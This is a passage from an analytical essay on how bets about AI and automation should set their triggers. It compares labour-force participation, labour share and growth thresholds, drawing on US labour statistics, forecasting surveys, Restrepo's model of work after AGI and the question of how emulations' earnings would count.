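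### Who counts as participating

The figure comes from a monthly survey of about 60,000 households, in which government interviewers ask what each adult did during one week. The denominator is the civilian non-institutional population aged 16 and over, about 275 million people. It excludes active-duty military personnel and people in institutions such as prisons and nursing homes. It has no upper age limit, so a 90-year-old retiree living at home lowers the rate as much as a 30-year-old who has stopped looking for work.

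The numerator is everyone who has a job or is looking for one. Anyone who did at least an hour of paid work in the survey week counts as employed. People without a job count as unemployed only if they could start work and have actively looked for it in the previous four weeks. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), 5.7 million people outside the labour force in August 2026 wanted a job but did not meet those conditions. They included 441,000 "discouraged workers", who believed there were no jobs for them.

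Statisticians weight the survey sample to match the Census Bureau's population estimates, which change every January. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Adjustments to Household Survey Population Estimates in January 2026* (2026) describes an unusually awkward change. The new estimates reduced the adult population by only 231,000, but they included fewer men aged 25 to 54 and more women over 65, who are less likely to work. Applying the new estimates to December 2025 was enough alone to lower the estimated labour force by 1.4 million and the participation rate from 62.1 to 61.7 per cent.

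The Bureau of Labor Statistics first published a figure of 62.5 per cent for January 2026, then revised it to 62.1 per cent with the new weights. It did not revise earlier months, so the official figures show the labour force shrinking by about a million in the year to November. Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, thinks it probably grew, citing an alternative series that spreads the adjustment back to April 2020 and shows a gain of 337,000 people. The Bureau's *Experimental series accounting for January 2026 population control effects* (2026) cautions that this method assumes the make-up of the population changed evenly over those years, and nobody knows whether it did.

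A difference of a few tenths of a point in the participation rate will matter to Hanson and Barnett only if the rate is already close to 10 per cent. Such differences matter much more in bets with thresholds closer to the current rate. The parties to those bets should specify whether the first published figure or the revised one counts, and whether crossing the threshold for a single month is enough.

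### The path since 1948

Participation was a little under 59 per cent in 1948. It rose to a peak of 67.3 per cent in early 2000, mainly because many more women took paid jobs, and has since fallen by 5.5 percentage points.

Ageing explains part of that loss. Abraham and Kearney (2020), in *Explaining the Decline in the US Employment-to-Population Ratio*, reviewed the evidence on a closely related measure, the share of adults who have a job, between 1999 and 2018. They found that ageing had a large effect, but that employment rates had also fallen among young and prime-age adults (those from 25 to 54). Weaker demand for labour, partly because of imports, helped to explain the fall in these age groups.

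Much of the second change has since reversed. The Economic Policy Institute's *US labor force participation* puts prime-age participation back at its 2001 level, and Employ America's *Labor Market Recap January 2026* (2026) puts it at its highest in nearly 25 years. Most of the remaining gap between 2000 and today is therefore probably due to an older population.

If participation keeps falling at its average pace since 2000, it will take about 250 years to reach the 10 per cent trigger. It has lost 5.5 points in just under 27 years, or about 0.2 points a year, and has another 51.8 points to fall. Leaving out the 0.4 points that came from the new weights raises the estimate to about 270 years. If participation lost a fixed proportion of its value each year, about 0.3 per cent, instead of a fixed number of points, it would take roughly 570 years. So the trigger can be met this century only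 if participation falls much faster than it has since 2000.

### What forecasters expect

The most detailed forecasts of participation come from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, the Forecasting Research Institute and several universities. The survey covered 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in companies or in policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate prediction, and 401 members of the public. It ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took eight hours on average, and the experts earned $100 an hour.

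The researchers contacted 4,866 experts, but only about 2.5 per cent were in the final sample. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, and the researchers reweighted their answers for experience and region. The researchers had also hoped to recruit famous economists, including Nobel laureates, but only two took part.

Participants forecast the participation rate at the start of 2030 and of 2050, first based on their own expectations for AI and then under three scenarios for what AI can do by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, costs no more and is just as reliable, and robots can help in any home or factory. Economists gave this scenario a 14 per cent chance on average. The scenarios describe only what AI can do, so participants had to judge how quickly employers would use it.

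| Median forecast of participation | 2030 | 2030, rapid AI progress | 2050 | 2050, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61.0% | 59.1% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 61.1% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 62.0% | 59.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| General public | 62.0% | 60.6% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

The lowest figure in the table is more than five times the Barnett threshold. The groups differ little, and even the AI experts expect most American adults to be working or looking for work two decades after machines surpass people at most tasks.

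Karger and colleagues attribute to AI roughly half of the fall in participation that economists expect in the rapid scenario. Participation falls 7 points by 2050 in that scenario, from 62 to 55 per cent, and 2.8 points in the slow one, where AI should displace few people. The difference of 4.2 points is about 60 per cent of the rapid scenario's fall, or 11 million people, which they round down to 10 million. They acknowledge that worlds with fast and slow AI progress would differ in other ways.

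A change of method can affect whether the nearer forecasts turn out to be right. Participation was 62.6 per cent in January 2025, so the economists' median forecast of 61 per cent for 2030 implied a fall of 1.6 points. The new weights, introduced in March 2026 just after the survey closed, lowered the measured rate by 0.4 points because the Census Bureau had counted more elderly women. A forecast of 61 per cent could therefore prove correct partly because of the revision.

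The medians don't show how uncertain the economists were about participation in the rapid scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary, also titled *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), gives their 80 per cent interval for 2050 as 45.5 to 61 per cent. When Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' individual distributions, about 14 per cent of the probability lay below 45 per cent. Multiplying that by the scenario's own 14 per cent probability gives a very rough estimate of 2 per cent for the chance that rapid AI progress takes participation below 45 per cent by 2050. This is little help in estimating the chance of a fall below 10 per cent, because the researchers grouped together everything below 45 per cent.

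Forecasters who assume AGI arrives expect far fewer people to work. In a July 2025 copy of Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, what will be the U.S.'s employment to population* (2024), the median forecast was that 37.5 per cent of the population would have a job, with half of the probability between 24 and 52 per cent. Only 23 forecasters had answered, and people who choose to forecast on such a question may take AGI more seriously than most economists do. Even this low median is nearly four times the Barnett threshold.

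Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they expected different effects from very capable AI, and much less because they disagreed about how fast AI would progress. Two people can therefore agree about the technology and still disagree about when, if ever, the Barnett bet will come due. If the economists' forecasts are right, either emulations or other AI could be the main source of growth for decades while more than half of adults remain in the labour force.

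### How the trigger could be met without automation

Ageing alone can't push the US labour force participation rate below 10 per cent. Nearly one in five Americans over 65 is in the labour force, so the overall rate would be nearly 20 per cent even if every adult were over 65 and participated at that group's current rate.

People would also have to retire much earlier, and someone would have to support them. The economists in the 2026 survey expected a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, to lower participation by about 2 points. That is a large effect for one policy but small compared with the 51.8 points that remain. If nine in ten adults live comfortably without working, and the country's goods and services don't come from abroad, machines are by far the most likely source. War or economic collapse could eliminate jobs without any machines, but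 many people would then look for work and so count as participants, and the government might stop carrying out the survey that measures participation.

The Bureau could also change its definitions. If it counted only full-time workers as employed, the rate would drop sharply but stay well above 10 per cent. Only a very strange definition would bring it below 10 per cent from anywhere near its present level. A change of definition would pose a greater risk once the rate was close to the threshold. If participation had fallen to 14 per cent, for example, excluding people who work fewer than ten hours a week might well determine the month in which the bet came due.

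If participation collapsed tomorrow for reasons unrelated to technology, the bet would trigger falsely and Barnett would win, because language models would be contributing something to GDP and emulations nothing. Hanson therefore has more reason than Barnett to want a clause requiring that automation caused the fall.

The risk is much greater at milder thresholds. In April 2020, during the first wave of Covid-19, the share of prime-age Americans with a job dipped just under 70 per cent. Anyone who had bet that AI would push it below 70 per cent could have claimed a win because of the pandemic if the terms didn't exclude other causes.

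### How automation could leave the trigger unmet

The biggest gap in the definition is that it ignores hours. Suppose machines took over nine tenths of every worker's tasks and employers cut the average week from 34.4 hours to about three and a half. The amount of human work would fall by 90 per cent, but every worker would still have a job, and participation would still be 61.8 per cent. *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* reports that forecasters expect a milder version of this, with the working week falling from 38 hours to 34. They also warn of "dark leisure", in which people do less while at work, so that even recorded hours would overstate how much they work.

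People who lose their jobs and keep looking for work remain in the labour force. If nine tenths of today's jobs vanished and everyone who lost one kept applying for others, the participation rate would not change, while unemployment would reach about 90 per cent. This is more plausible if benefits depend on proof of job search, since millions of people could keep applying to firms with no vacancies in order to keep their income. A bet that settles on a fall in participation would then stay open.

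Jobs may survive even when machines can do all or most of the work. *A Taxonomy of Jobs Deeply Resistant to TAI Automation* considers AI that outperforms humans in all cognitive and physical work, and notes that it might not be cheaper than a person. The law may also require a human judge or signature, and customers may prefer a human priest, nanny or footballer. On Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, one forecaster expects many jobs to last until 2030 because part of each still needs a person, even if machines can do the rest.

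It wouldn't take many such jobs to keep the Barnett bet open. A tenth of the adult population is about 28 million people. Care and service workers made up 46 per cent of the labour force in 2025, or nearly 80 million people. If a little over a third of them kept working, participation would stay above 10 per cent even if every other job disappeared. The economists in the 2026 survey expect this group's share of the labour force to grow, to 57 per cent by 2050 with rapid AI progress.

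Governments could also create work. In the same survey, 57 per cent of the public but only 14 per cent of economists supported a federal job guarantee. If the government introduced one after mass automation, tens of millions of people might hold jobs that added almost nothing to output. In the economist Pascual Restrepo's model of work after AGI, people can also keep working while their share of national income shrinks towards zero.

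Emulations could also make the trigger fail. If the law came to treat ems as people and the Census Bureau added them to the adult population, they would raise the participation rate, because nearly all of them would be working. A country with a billion working ems and 275 million idle humans would have a rate of about 78 per cent, so Hanson could not collect even though he had been right about almost everything. The bettors could prevent this by specifying the participation of biological humans.

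### Other measures

The employment-population ratio is the share of a group that has a job, so unlike the participation rate, it falls when people lose their jobs but keep looking for work. Between February and April 2020, participation fell only from 63.3 to 60.1 per cent, because many people who had lost their jobs still counted as unemployed and therefore as part of the labour force. The employment-population ratio fell to 51.3 per cent. Metaculus' *Will the US employment-population ratio fall below the COVID-19 low (51.3%)* (2023) uses that low as its threshold. In a copy from October 2025, forecasters gave an 8 per cent chance of a month below it by 2030, "due to AI or otherwise".

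Restricting the ratio to prime-age adults removes most of the effect of ageing and longer education. Chandar makes a similar choice in *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor*, where he defines "net job losses" from AI as a fall in prime-age participation. He expects such a fall, but accepts that defining job losses by hours or wages would also be reasonable. The prime-age ratio would be a better trigger than overall participation for nearly any bet about automation. Its main drawback is that it ignores older workers, who might be the first to leave the workforce if AI made their skills obsolete.

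The unemployment rate is the most familiar measure and the worst one for a bet over decades. It counts people without jobs only if they are looking for work, so it can fall when people give up. In November 2026 it fell from 4.1 to 4.0 per cent, although employers cut 6,000 jobs and the labour force shrank by 178,000. At the Barnett threshold, unemployment could be 4 per cent, with one adult in ten in the labour force and almost all of them employed. The rate works better for sudden shocks, because people who have just lost a job usually look for another. Vasco Grilo and David Manheim, who both write about forecasting and AI risk, have a bet on unemployment, so their bet will capture a wave of dismissals more reliably than a slow withdrawal from work.

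Hours worked come closest to measuring how much human labour the economy still uses. In November, 59.3 per cent of adults had a job, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report (Payrolls and Unemployment)* (2026). Multiplying that share by the average week of 34.4 hours gives about 20 hours of work per adult per week. This is approximate, since the average week covers private payroll jobs and some people have two jobs. With the same average week, 10 per cent participation would mean a little over 3 hours per adult. A trigger at 3 hours would catch both the three-and-a-half-hour week and the disappearance of jobs, though dark leisure could still keep it from being met.

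| Measure | November 2026 | What could cross a threshold without automation | What could hide automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation, age 16 and over | 61.8% | Much earlier retirement | Fruitless job search, short hours, token jobs |
| Employment-population ratio, age 16 and over | 59.3% | Ageing, recession | Short hours, token jobs |
| Employment-population ratio, ages 25 to 54 | 80.7% | Deep recession, pandemic | Short hours, token jobs |
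| Unemployment rate | 4.0% | Recession | People who stop looking |
| Hours worked per adult | About 20 a week | Ageing, recession, a taste for leisure | Idle hours that count as work |

### Bets and markets on employment

Hanson also debated the effect of AI on jobs with Daniel Colson on Twitter. Colson then suggested the question that became Manifold's *In 20 years, will the employment:population ratio for prime-age Americans be below* 70 per cent. A specified data series will settle the question, which closes in 2043. The fall can have any cause, so a severe recession in the final year would count.

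The prime-age employment ratio would have to drop 10.7 points from its November 2026 level. Prime-age adults are a little under half of the adult population, so this would lower the ratio for all adults by about 5 points. That is slightly more than the drop the economists in the 2026 survey attribute to AI by 2050 in a scenario they think unlikely. Manifold nevertheless showed a 50 per cent chance. Only 18 people had traded, using play money they won't get back for years, so the 50 per cent may reflect little more than a lack of interest.

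One trader also seems to have misread the question. He thought the ratio more likely to "remain" under 70 per cent than to rise above it, and cited 60.2 per cent for February 2023. That figure covers everyone aged 16 and over, and the prime-age ratio was already about 80 per cent. Metaculus has a question with the same threshold but a 2035 deadline, *Will the U.S. employment-population ratio for ages 25-54 fall below 70%*. "Fall below" suggests that one month below that level might be enough, whereas Colson's question depends on the level after twenty years.

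In February 2026 the essayist Freddie deBoer, a critic of AI forecasts, also offered an employment bet to Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and takes the prospect of rapid AI progress seriously. Such a bet needs a threshold that a believer in rapid progress expects employment to cross and a sceptic doesn't. The 2026 survey suggests that this threshold is hard to find, since many people who expect remarkable AI also expect fairly ordinary employment.

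Even a well-chosen threshold can be miscalculated. Manifold's *Before what year will AI take 50% of human jobes?* was to count a year if either of two conditions was met. The broad unemployment rate, which includes some people who have stopped looking and part-timers who want full-time work, had to reach 50 per cent, or participation had to drop "by 50% or more from its 2024 baseline of 62.5%". The author gave the second threshold as 46.9 per cent or lower, but half of 62.5 is 31.25, and 46.9 is what remains after a fall of a quarter. The incorrect figure probably came from a companion market, Manifold's *Before what year will AI take 25% of human jobs?*, where 46.9 is correct.

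A later version on Manifold uses the correct figure, 31.3. The creator later cancelled that version as "not clearly phrased", according to Manifold, and linked to a replacement. Traders on a similar Manifold question with the corrected figure, *Will AI take 50% of human jobs before 2045?*, put the chance at 15 per cent.

A participation rate of 46.9 per cent lies just inside the economists' 80 per cent interval for 2050 with rapid AI progress, while 31.3 per cent is far outside it. If participation had settled at 40 per cent, both sides could have claimed to win by quoting the contract correctly, one citing its number and the other its words. A third reading was also possible, because people often say "per cent" when they mean percentage points. A fall of 50 points from 62.5 per cent would leave 12.5 per cent. The reported Barnett trigger avoids this ambiguity because it states a level and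 no baseline.

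## Labour-share thresholds as triggers

Labour-force participation can stay high after machines take over most of the work, if people keep short weeks or token jobs. A trigger based on the labour share, the part of national income paid for work, would catch many of these cases because it depends on what workers earn rather than how many there are. But published measures of the labour share differ by more than ten percentage points, and none has a rule for how to treat what an emulated brain earns.

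### How statisticians calculate it

The labour share of a sector is the compensation of its workers divided by the value of its output at current prices, according to *Nonfinancial Corporations Sector* (2026), a page on FRED, the Federal Reserve's data site. Compensation includes wages and employers' contributions to benefits. Versions of this measure differ in what else they include in the numerator and denominator.

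The first difficulty is dividing self-employed people's income between labour and capital. A plumber with her own business earns income from both her work and her van and tools, and no record separates the two. econjared's *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?* points out that a fair amount of national income is ambiguous in this way. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) assumes that the self-employed earn the same per hour for their work as employees in their sector. If the plumber makes $100,000 from 2,000 hours and employees average $35 an hour, $70,000 counts as labour income and $30,000 as capital income. A measure that includes only employees' compensation counts none of the $100,000 as labour income.

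The Bureau's assumption works fairly well under automation. If the plumber's AI agents raised her income to $10 million while she worked the same hours, the labour part would still be $70,000.

Depreciation matters because some of each year's output only replaces worn-out equipment. The gross labour share is pay divided by output, and the net share subtracts depreciation from output first. Wolfers, in *How many cents of every dollar of income go to workers?*, has students look up the figures for American corporations and decide whether depreciation changes the conclusion. It can, because the two shares can move in opposite directions. With output of 100, pay of 60 and depreciation of 15, the gross share is 60 per cent and the net share 71 per cent. If firms switch to computers that last only a few years, depreciation might rise to 25 while pay falls to 55 and output stays the same. The gross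 share then drops to 55 per cent, but the net share rises to 73 per cent.

The measured labour share depends on how accountants treat software and other intellectual property. Suppose a firm sells goods worth 100 and pays 60 in wages, of which 10 goes to programmers who write software for the firm's own use. If accountants treat the software as a running cost, output is 100 and the labour share is 60 per cent. If they treat it as an investment, the firm has also produced an asset worth 10, so output is 110 and the share is 54.5 per cent. US national accountants have treated software as investment since 1999, and research and development since 2013. They would presumably do the same for trained AI models, so heavy spending on models could lower the measured share before the models replaced any workers.

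### The US record

The American labour share was stable for decades after the Second World War and has fallen since about 2000. It was between 62.7 and 64.5 per cent in the first half of the 1950s, according to the Penn World Table, an academic dataset reproduced in FRED's *Share of Labour Compensation in GDP at Current National Prices* (2026). It fell from 69 per cent in 2000 to 61 per cent in 2022 on the measure used by Joel Prakken, a former chief US economist at S&P Global, in Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026).

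The two main official measures of the labour share reached record lows in 2026. The Bureau's series for businesses outside farming, which starts in 1947, was 53.0 per cent in the third quarter. The Bureau's indices of labour costs and prices imply that the share was about 56.5 per cent in 2017. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports the Commerce Department's figure for employees' compensation in the same quarter, which was 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income, the total income from production in the country. If the figure for the whole year is also below half, 2026 will be the first such year since 1929.

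| Measure | Labour income | Divided by | Earlier level | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | Employees' pay and an estimate for the self-employed | Output of nonfarm businesses | About 56.5% in 2017 | 53.0%, third quarter of 2026 |
| Commerce Department | Employees' pay only | Income of the whole economy | At least 50% every year from 1930 to 2025 | 49.6%, third quarter of 2026 |
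| Prakken | Workers' income in private nonfarm business | Output of that sector less taxes on production and imports | 69% in 2000 | 61% in 2022, no decline by early 2026 |

A bet that comes due when "the labour share falls below 50 per cent" would therefore already be due on the Commerce Department's figure, but the Bureau's would have to fall another three percentage points, so both sides could cite a government statistic. The two figures also cover different parts of the economy, since the Bureau's leaves out government, nonprofit institutions and households, including the value of owner-occupied housing.

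Revisions can decide a labour-share bet too. In August 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) put the share for the second quarter at 52.9 per cent, then lowered it to 52.8 per cent in a later release. In the autumn the Bureau incorporated national accounts revised back to 2021, and its new indices imply a share of about 53.4 per cent for the same quarter. A trigger set to fire below 53 per cent would have fired in August, although by November the revised share was above the threshold.

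Prakken thinks the recent fall has nothing to do with AI. Taxes on production and imports raise the value of output without going to workers or owners, so he leaves them out of the denominator, while the Bureau includes them. American customs duties have risen sharply. Suppose workers receive 55 out of an output of 100 that includes 8 in such taxes. The share is 55 per cent on the Bureau's method and 59.8 per cent on his. If new duties add 2 to the value of output and nobody's pay or profit changes, the Bureau's figure drops to 53.9 per cent while his stays the same. With duties removed, he finds no decline since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. He expects AI to lower the share eventually and calls such a fall the "surefire marker" that firms have adopted AI agents, but higher tariffs can also lower the share on the Bureau's measure.

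A lower share doesn't have to mean lower pay or fewer jobs either. Fortune (2026) quotes the labour economist Raymond Robertson as saying that the fall in late 2025 had to reflect falling earnings or falling numbers of people. But the Bureau's revised data show that real hourly compensation rose by 1.2 per cent and hours worked by 0.4 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2025, while output rose faster than total pay.

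### The Metaculus forecasts for 2035

At its average rate of decline since 2017, the Bureau's series would take about 110 years to fall to 10 per cent. Forecasters on Metaculus expect a faster decline over the next decade, but still far too slow to reach 10 per cent soon. When Metaculus launched its hub of forecasts on labour and automation, the median forecast was that the labour share would fall from 62.1 per cent to 55.6 per cent by 2035. That forecast has since risen and then fallen.

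| Date of forecast | Forecasters for 2035 | Median for 2030 | Median for 2035 | Middle half of the distribution for 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | Not stated | Not stated | 55.6% | Not stated |
| 5 June 2026 | 28 | 59.1% | 57.1% | 51.0–61.1% |
| 18 October 2026 | 45 | 57.8% | 54.9% | 50.7–58.9% |

Metaculus' median forecast for 2035 fell by 2.2 points between June and October. The lower quartile hardly moved, and most of the change was in the upper quartile. Forecasters had largely stopped expecting the labour share to stay near its present level, but they were not much more pessimistic about how low it might go. Some of the change may also come from the 17 extra people who had answered by October.

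Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, which takes a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. It also employs five professional forecasters, who must explain their reasoning as well. Metaculus admits that these questions run for longer than its usual ones, so its good record is a weaker guide here. It has no question that isolates AI's effect on the labour share, but it does for employment. In October the median forecast was that total employment would fall by 3.3 per cent by 2035, but by only 0.8 per cent if AI stopped improving on benchmarks. Forecasters therefore seem to attribute most of the expected job losses to further progress in AI.

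The forecasts don't fit together very well. Metaculus forecasters expect output per hour to rise by 29 per cent by 2035 and the median hourly wage by only 3 per cent, presumably after inflation. If average pay rose no faster than the median wage, the labour share would fall to about 50 per cent. For the share to end at 54.9 per cent, average pay would have to rise by about 14 per cent, with most of the gains going to people who earn more than the median. That is possible, but the forecasters may equally have answered each question without checking it against the others.

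There is some doubt about the denominator too. Metaculus' question is now titled *What will the labor share of national income (%) be*, and national income excludes depreciation. In June, its web address still referred to gross domestic income, which includes depreciation. The starting point of 62.1 per cent fits national income. If the denominator were gross domestic income, the Commerce Department's figure of 49.6 per cent would already be below the middle half of the forecast for 2035.

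### How capital replaces or supports labour

Whether labour's share could fall to 10 per cent depends largely on how easily capital can replace workers. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, *s*. If capital becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to labour, firms raise the amount of capital they use per worker by *s* per cent. When *s* is 1, the extra quantity exactly offsets the lower price and capital's share of income doesn't change, but when *s* is above 1, capital's share rises.

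With a constant *s*, and with workers and capital each earning what they add to output, the shares follow

capital share ÷ labour share = *c* × (capital per worker)^((*s* − 1)/*s*),

where *c* is a constant. Start from a labour share of 60 per cent, so that the ratio is 40/60, or 0.667, and multiply capital per worker by ten. If *s* is 2, the exponent is one half and the ratio rises by the square root of ten, to 2.11. The labour share is then 1/(1 + 2.11), or 32 per cent. If *s* is 0.5, the exponent is −1, the ratio falls to 0.067 and the labour share rises to 94 per cent, because workers have become the scarce ingredient.

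| Elasticity *s* | Labour share after a tenfold rise in capital per worker | After a hundredfold rise | Rise needed to reach 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 94% | 99% | Never |
| 1 | 60% | 60% | Never |
| 1.5 | 41% | 24% | About 2,500-fold |
| 2 | 32% | 13% | About 180-fold |
| Perfect substitutes | 13% | 1.5% | 13.5-fold |

Two people could agree about how much computing the world will build and still disagree widely on a labour-share bet, because one thinks the elasticity *s* is slightly above 1 and the other thinks it is 2. Prakken argues that AI agents, because they are near-perfect substitutes for some workers, push *s* for the whole economy above its traditional value of 1, just as the price of using them falls quickly.

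The formula also shows how labour's share can fall while pay rises. In the tenfold example with *s* at 2, output per worker rises about 3.5-fold and wages rise by 86 per cent, although labour's share nearly halves. But the formula treats all capital as one thing and keeps *s* fixed. A technology that could first help workers and later replace them would change *s*, and past data would be a poor guide to the final value of *s*.

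### Work and wages in Restrepo's model

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy with many kinds of work and makes two main assumptions. The first is AGI, by which Restrepo means that some finite amount of computing can replace any kind of human work, including physical work if computers control machines. The second is that the supply of computing grows without limit.

He then divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work is essential to growth, so if its quantity stays fixed while the economy expands, its price rises without limit. Energy production, logistics and science are likely examples. Supplementary work, perhaps including crafts, hospitality and the work of judges, is valuable, but the economy can keep growing without more of it.

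Machines eventually take part in all the bottleneck work. Suppose only people maintained the power grid. As computing kept expanding everything else, the limited number of workers would make an extra hour of maintenance ever more valuable, until it was worth more than the computing needed to do it. Firms would then automate it. Restrepo uses this argument against the common claim that comparative advantage will always reserve some essential jobs for people. Such specialisation would leave the economy with ever more of some essentials and a fixed amount of others.

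Wages then depend on the cost of computing. If the computing that could replace an accountant for a year would earn $80,000 elsewhere, no firm will pay her much more than that. Firms won't get her for much less either, because hiring her frees that computing for other uses. People who do supplementary work that nobody has automated earn less than automating it would cost, because otherwise a firm would automate it.

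Output therefore grows with computing while each person's contribution stays fixed. If *H* is the computing needed to replace all human workers and *Q* is the computing that exists, labour's share can't exceed

*H* ÷ (*Q* + *H*),

which tends to zero as *Q* grows. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second and that all the world's computers perform about 10^21. Four billion workers at the lower brain estimate come to 4 × 10^25. To force the labour share down to 10 per cent, computing would have to be nine times that, or about 360,000 times today's capacity. Capacity grew about a thousandfold between 2007 and the early 2020s, and at that pace it would take roughly thirty years. The upper brain estimate adds another decade. This is only a rough guide, because it assumes that AI needs as much computing as a brain does, and the limit applies only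 once machines can do all the essential work.

People may nevertheless keep their jobs. Restrepo shows that total wages can't fall below their level before AGI, since workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. If output rises twentyfold and total wages double, a labour share of 60 per cent falls to 6 per cent, which would fire a trigger set at 10 per cent. But if everyone who works now continues to, participation is still 61.8 per cent, and the Barnett trigger is no closer than it is today.

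But the model assumes high participation, because Restrepo takes the supply of each skill as given and leaves out the choice between work and leisure. If governments or families share out the income from computing, many people may decide that working for a wage isn't worth their time. The two triggers could then fire within a few years of each other, with the order depending partly on how the country distributes its wealth.

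Restrepo's proof about wages also fails if people and computers compete for land, energy or other limited resources, because people in a zone without AI would have to bid for them too. This wouldn't stop the labour share from falling, because the income would go to the owners of the land and energy.

The path could also be uneven. If computing power limits progress, people move gradually from one task to another. If computing power is plentiful and progress depends on better algorithms, each breakthrough can suddenly cut some wages, while people whose skills machines can't yet match earn large premiums. A bet could allow for this by requiring the share to stay below the threshold for several years.

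### Work that people want humans to do

Restrepo argues that enough computing can make up for a missing human touch, even in jobs like therapy and nursing, where many people doubt that a machine could replace a person. He imagines an AI therapist that has perfect knowledge of the patient, is always available and never tires, and asks whether anyone would still insist on seeing a human. If the system is too expensive, human therapists keep their jobs, but its cost still limits what they can charge.

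This is a good answer where people want the result of the work, such as a cure or relief from anxiety, but a much weaker one where they want a person to do it. People watch marathons to see humans run, and no amount of computing turns a robot into a human runner. For such work the first assumption fails, and the labour share depends on how much people spend on that work. If they always spent a fifth of their income on human-made services, and three quarters of that went to wages, the labour share would settle at 15 per cent however much computing there was, and a trigger at 10 per cent would never fire.

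It is unclear whether rich people would go on spending that much. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* argues that the labour share will probably approach zero eventually. It also describes two ways the share could stay positive with little effect on who holds influence. The share might settle at a very low level, say below 5 per cent, or a few top entertainers might earn nearly all the remaining wages. A trigger at 10 per cent would fire in the first case but might not in the second, because the labour share counts all pay and a few stars could keep it above the threshold after nearly everyone else had stopped earning. Bettors who care about ordinary workers could exclude the top 1 per cent of earners from the measure.

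### What an emulation earns

When a firm pays to use a language model, the payment is plainly capital income for the model's owner. An em's earnings are harder to classify. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts employees' compensation and an estimate of self-employed people's pay as labour income, but those definitions weren't written with software in mind. If a firm owns an em and rents out copies, their earnings look like income from any other software, but they look like wages if the law makes the em a person with an employment contract.

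Suppose total income is 1,000. Biological humans earn 50 from work, ems bring in 600, and other capital earns the remaining 350. If ems are property, the labour share is 5 per cent, and a trigger at 10 per cent has fired. If they are employees, the labour share is 65 per cent, higher than the Bureau's figure today, even though machines do nearly all the work. The trigger does not fire if statisticians count more than a twelfth of the ems' earnings as wages, because adding more than 50 to the humans' 50 lifts the labour share above 10 per cent.

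In his book, Hanson expects competition to push ems' wages down towards the cost of running them, so the ems might pay 570 of the 600 to the owners of their hardware. If statisticians treated those payments as a cost and counted only the remaining 30 as labour income, the share would be 8 per cent and the trigger would fire. But official wage figures don't subtract what employees spend to stay alive, so the wages of employed ems would probably count in full.

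The Bureau's method would be even harder to apply to self-employed ems, because it estimates labour income by multiplying hours worked by the hourly pay of employees. An em that runs a thousand times as fast as a person can do a thousand hours of work in one clock hour. If the Bureau counted that as one hour, it would assign almost all of the em's income to capital, whereas counting the thousand hours the em experienced would assign much more of it to labour.

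As with participation, this uncertainty hurts only the side that bets on emulation. Suppose ems have a 3 per cent chance of coming first, and in half of those cases the law would treat them as workers, so the trigger would never fire. If ordinary AI always fires the trigger, the fair odds against Hanson when the bet comes due lengthen from 32 to 1 to about 65 to 1. A similar remedy is to count only the pay of biological humans as labour income, but keep everything the ems produce in the total.

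## Growth thresholds as triggers

A growth threshold avoids the question of whether an em's earnings are wages, because total output is the same however statisticians divide it. Four recent wagers use growth thresholds, and the same path of the world economy could settle them differently even though their conditions look similar.

| Bet | Growth condition | Compared with | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
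| Barnett and Sanders | World output above 130%, or world energy use above 130% | Highest earlier year | 1 January 2043 |
| Barnett and Caplan | World output above 130% | Highest earlier year | 1 January 2043 |
| Caplan and Karnofsky | World output at least four times as high, or at most half | 2024 | End of 2044 |
| Moll and others | US real GDP per person at least 15% higher | Highest quarter up to a year before | End of 2033 |

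### Thirty per cent in a year

Barnett expects very fast growth because an AI workforce can expand much faster than a human one. Factories can build hardware quickly, and software costs almost nothing to copy. In the passage that Bet On It reproduces, he accepts that physical limits would eventually slow growth, though perhaps not until growth rates were extremely high by today's standards.

Caplan replies that hundreds of bottlenecks hold back any technology, however great it seems. He considers the political ones the worst, since builders can wait a decade for permits. He asks how world output could "more than double in a year" under such rules, but he would lose the bet even if it grew by only slightly more than 30 per cent.

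Sanders has a different reason for doubt. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) multiply the probabilities of the many steps they think transformative AGI requires. They define it as something like AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, which excludes AI that is superhuman but expensive. The bet doesn't depend on that definition. Barnett could win with AI that left many tasks to people, and could lose if AI met the definition in 2042 but growth had not yet risen.

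His bets compare whole years, so a boom has to last longer than the wording suggests. Suppose output is flat throughout one year and then grows at an annual rate of 30 per cent from the first day of the next. By the end of the second year, output is 30 per cent higher, but its average for that year is only about 14 per cent above the first year's. The condition requires annual average output to rise by more than 30 per cent, so a boom that began in January 2042 would probably come too late.

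The threshold also applies to world output. The United States produces about a quarter of that at market exchange rates. If the rest of the world grew by 3 per cent, American output would have to rise by about 110 per cent in a year to lift world output by 30 per cent. If the bettors converted currencies by purchasing power instead, the American share would be nearer 15 per cent and the required rise about 180 per cent. Caplan's published terms for his bet with Barnett don't specify a conversion method or a data source.

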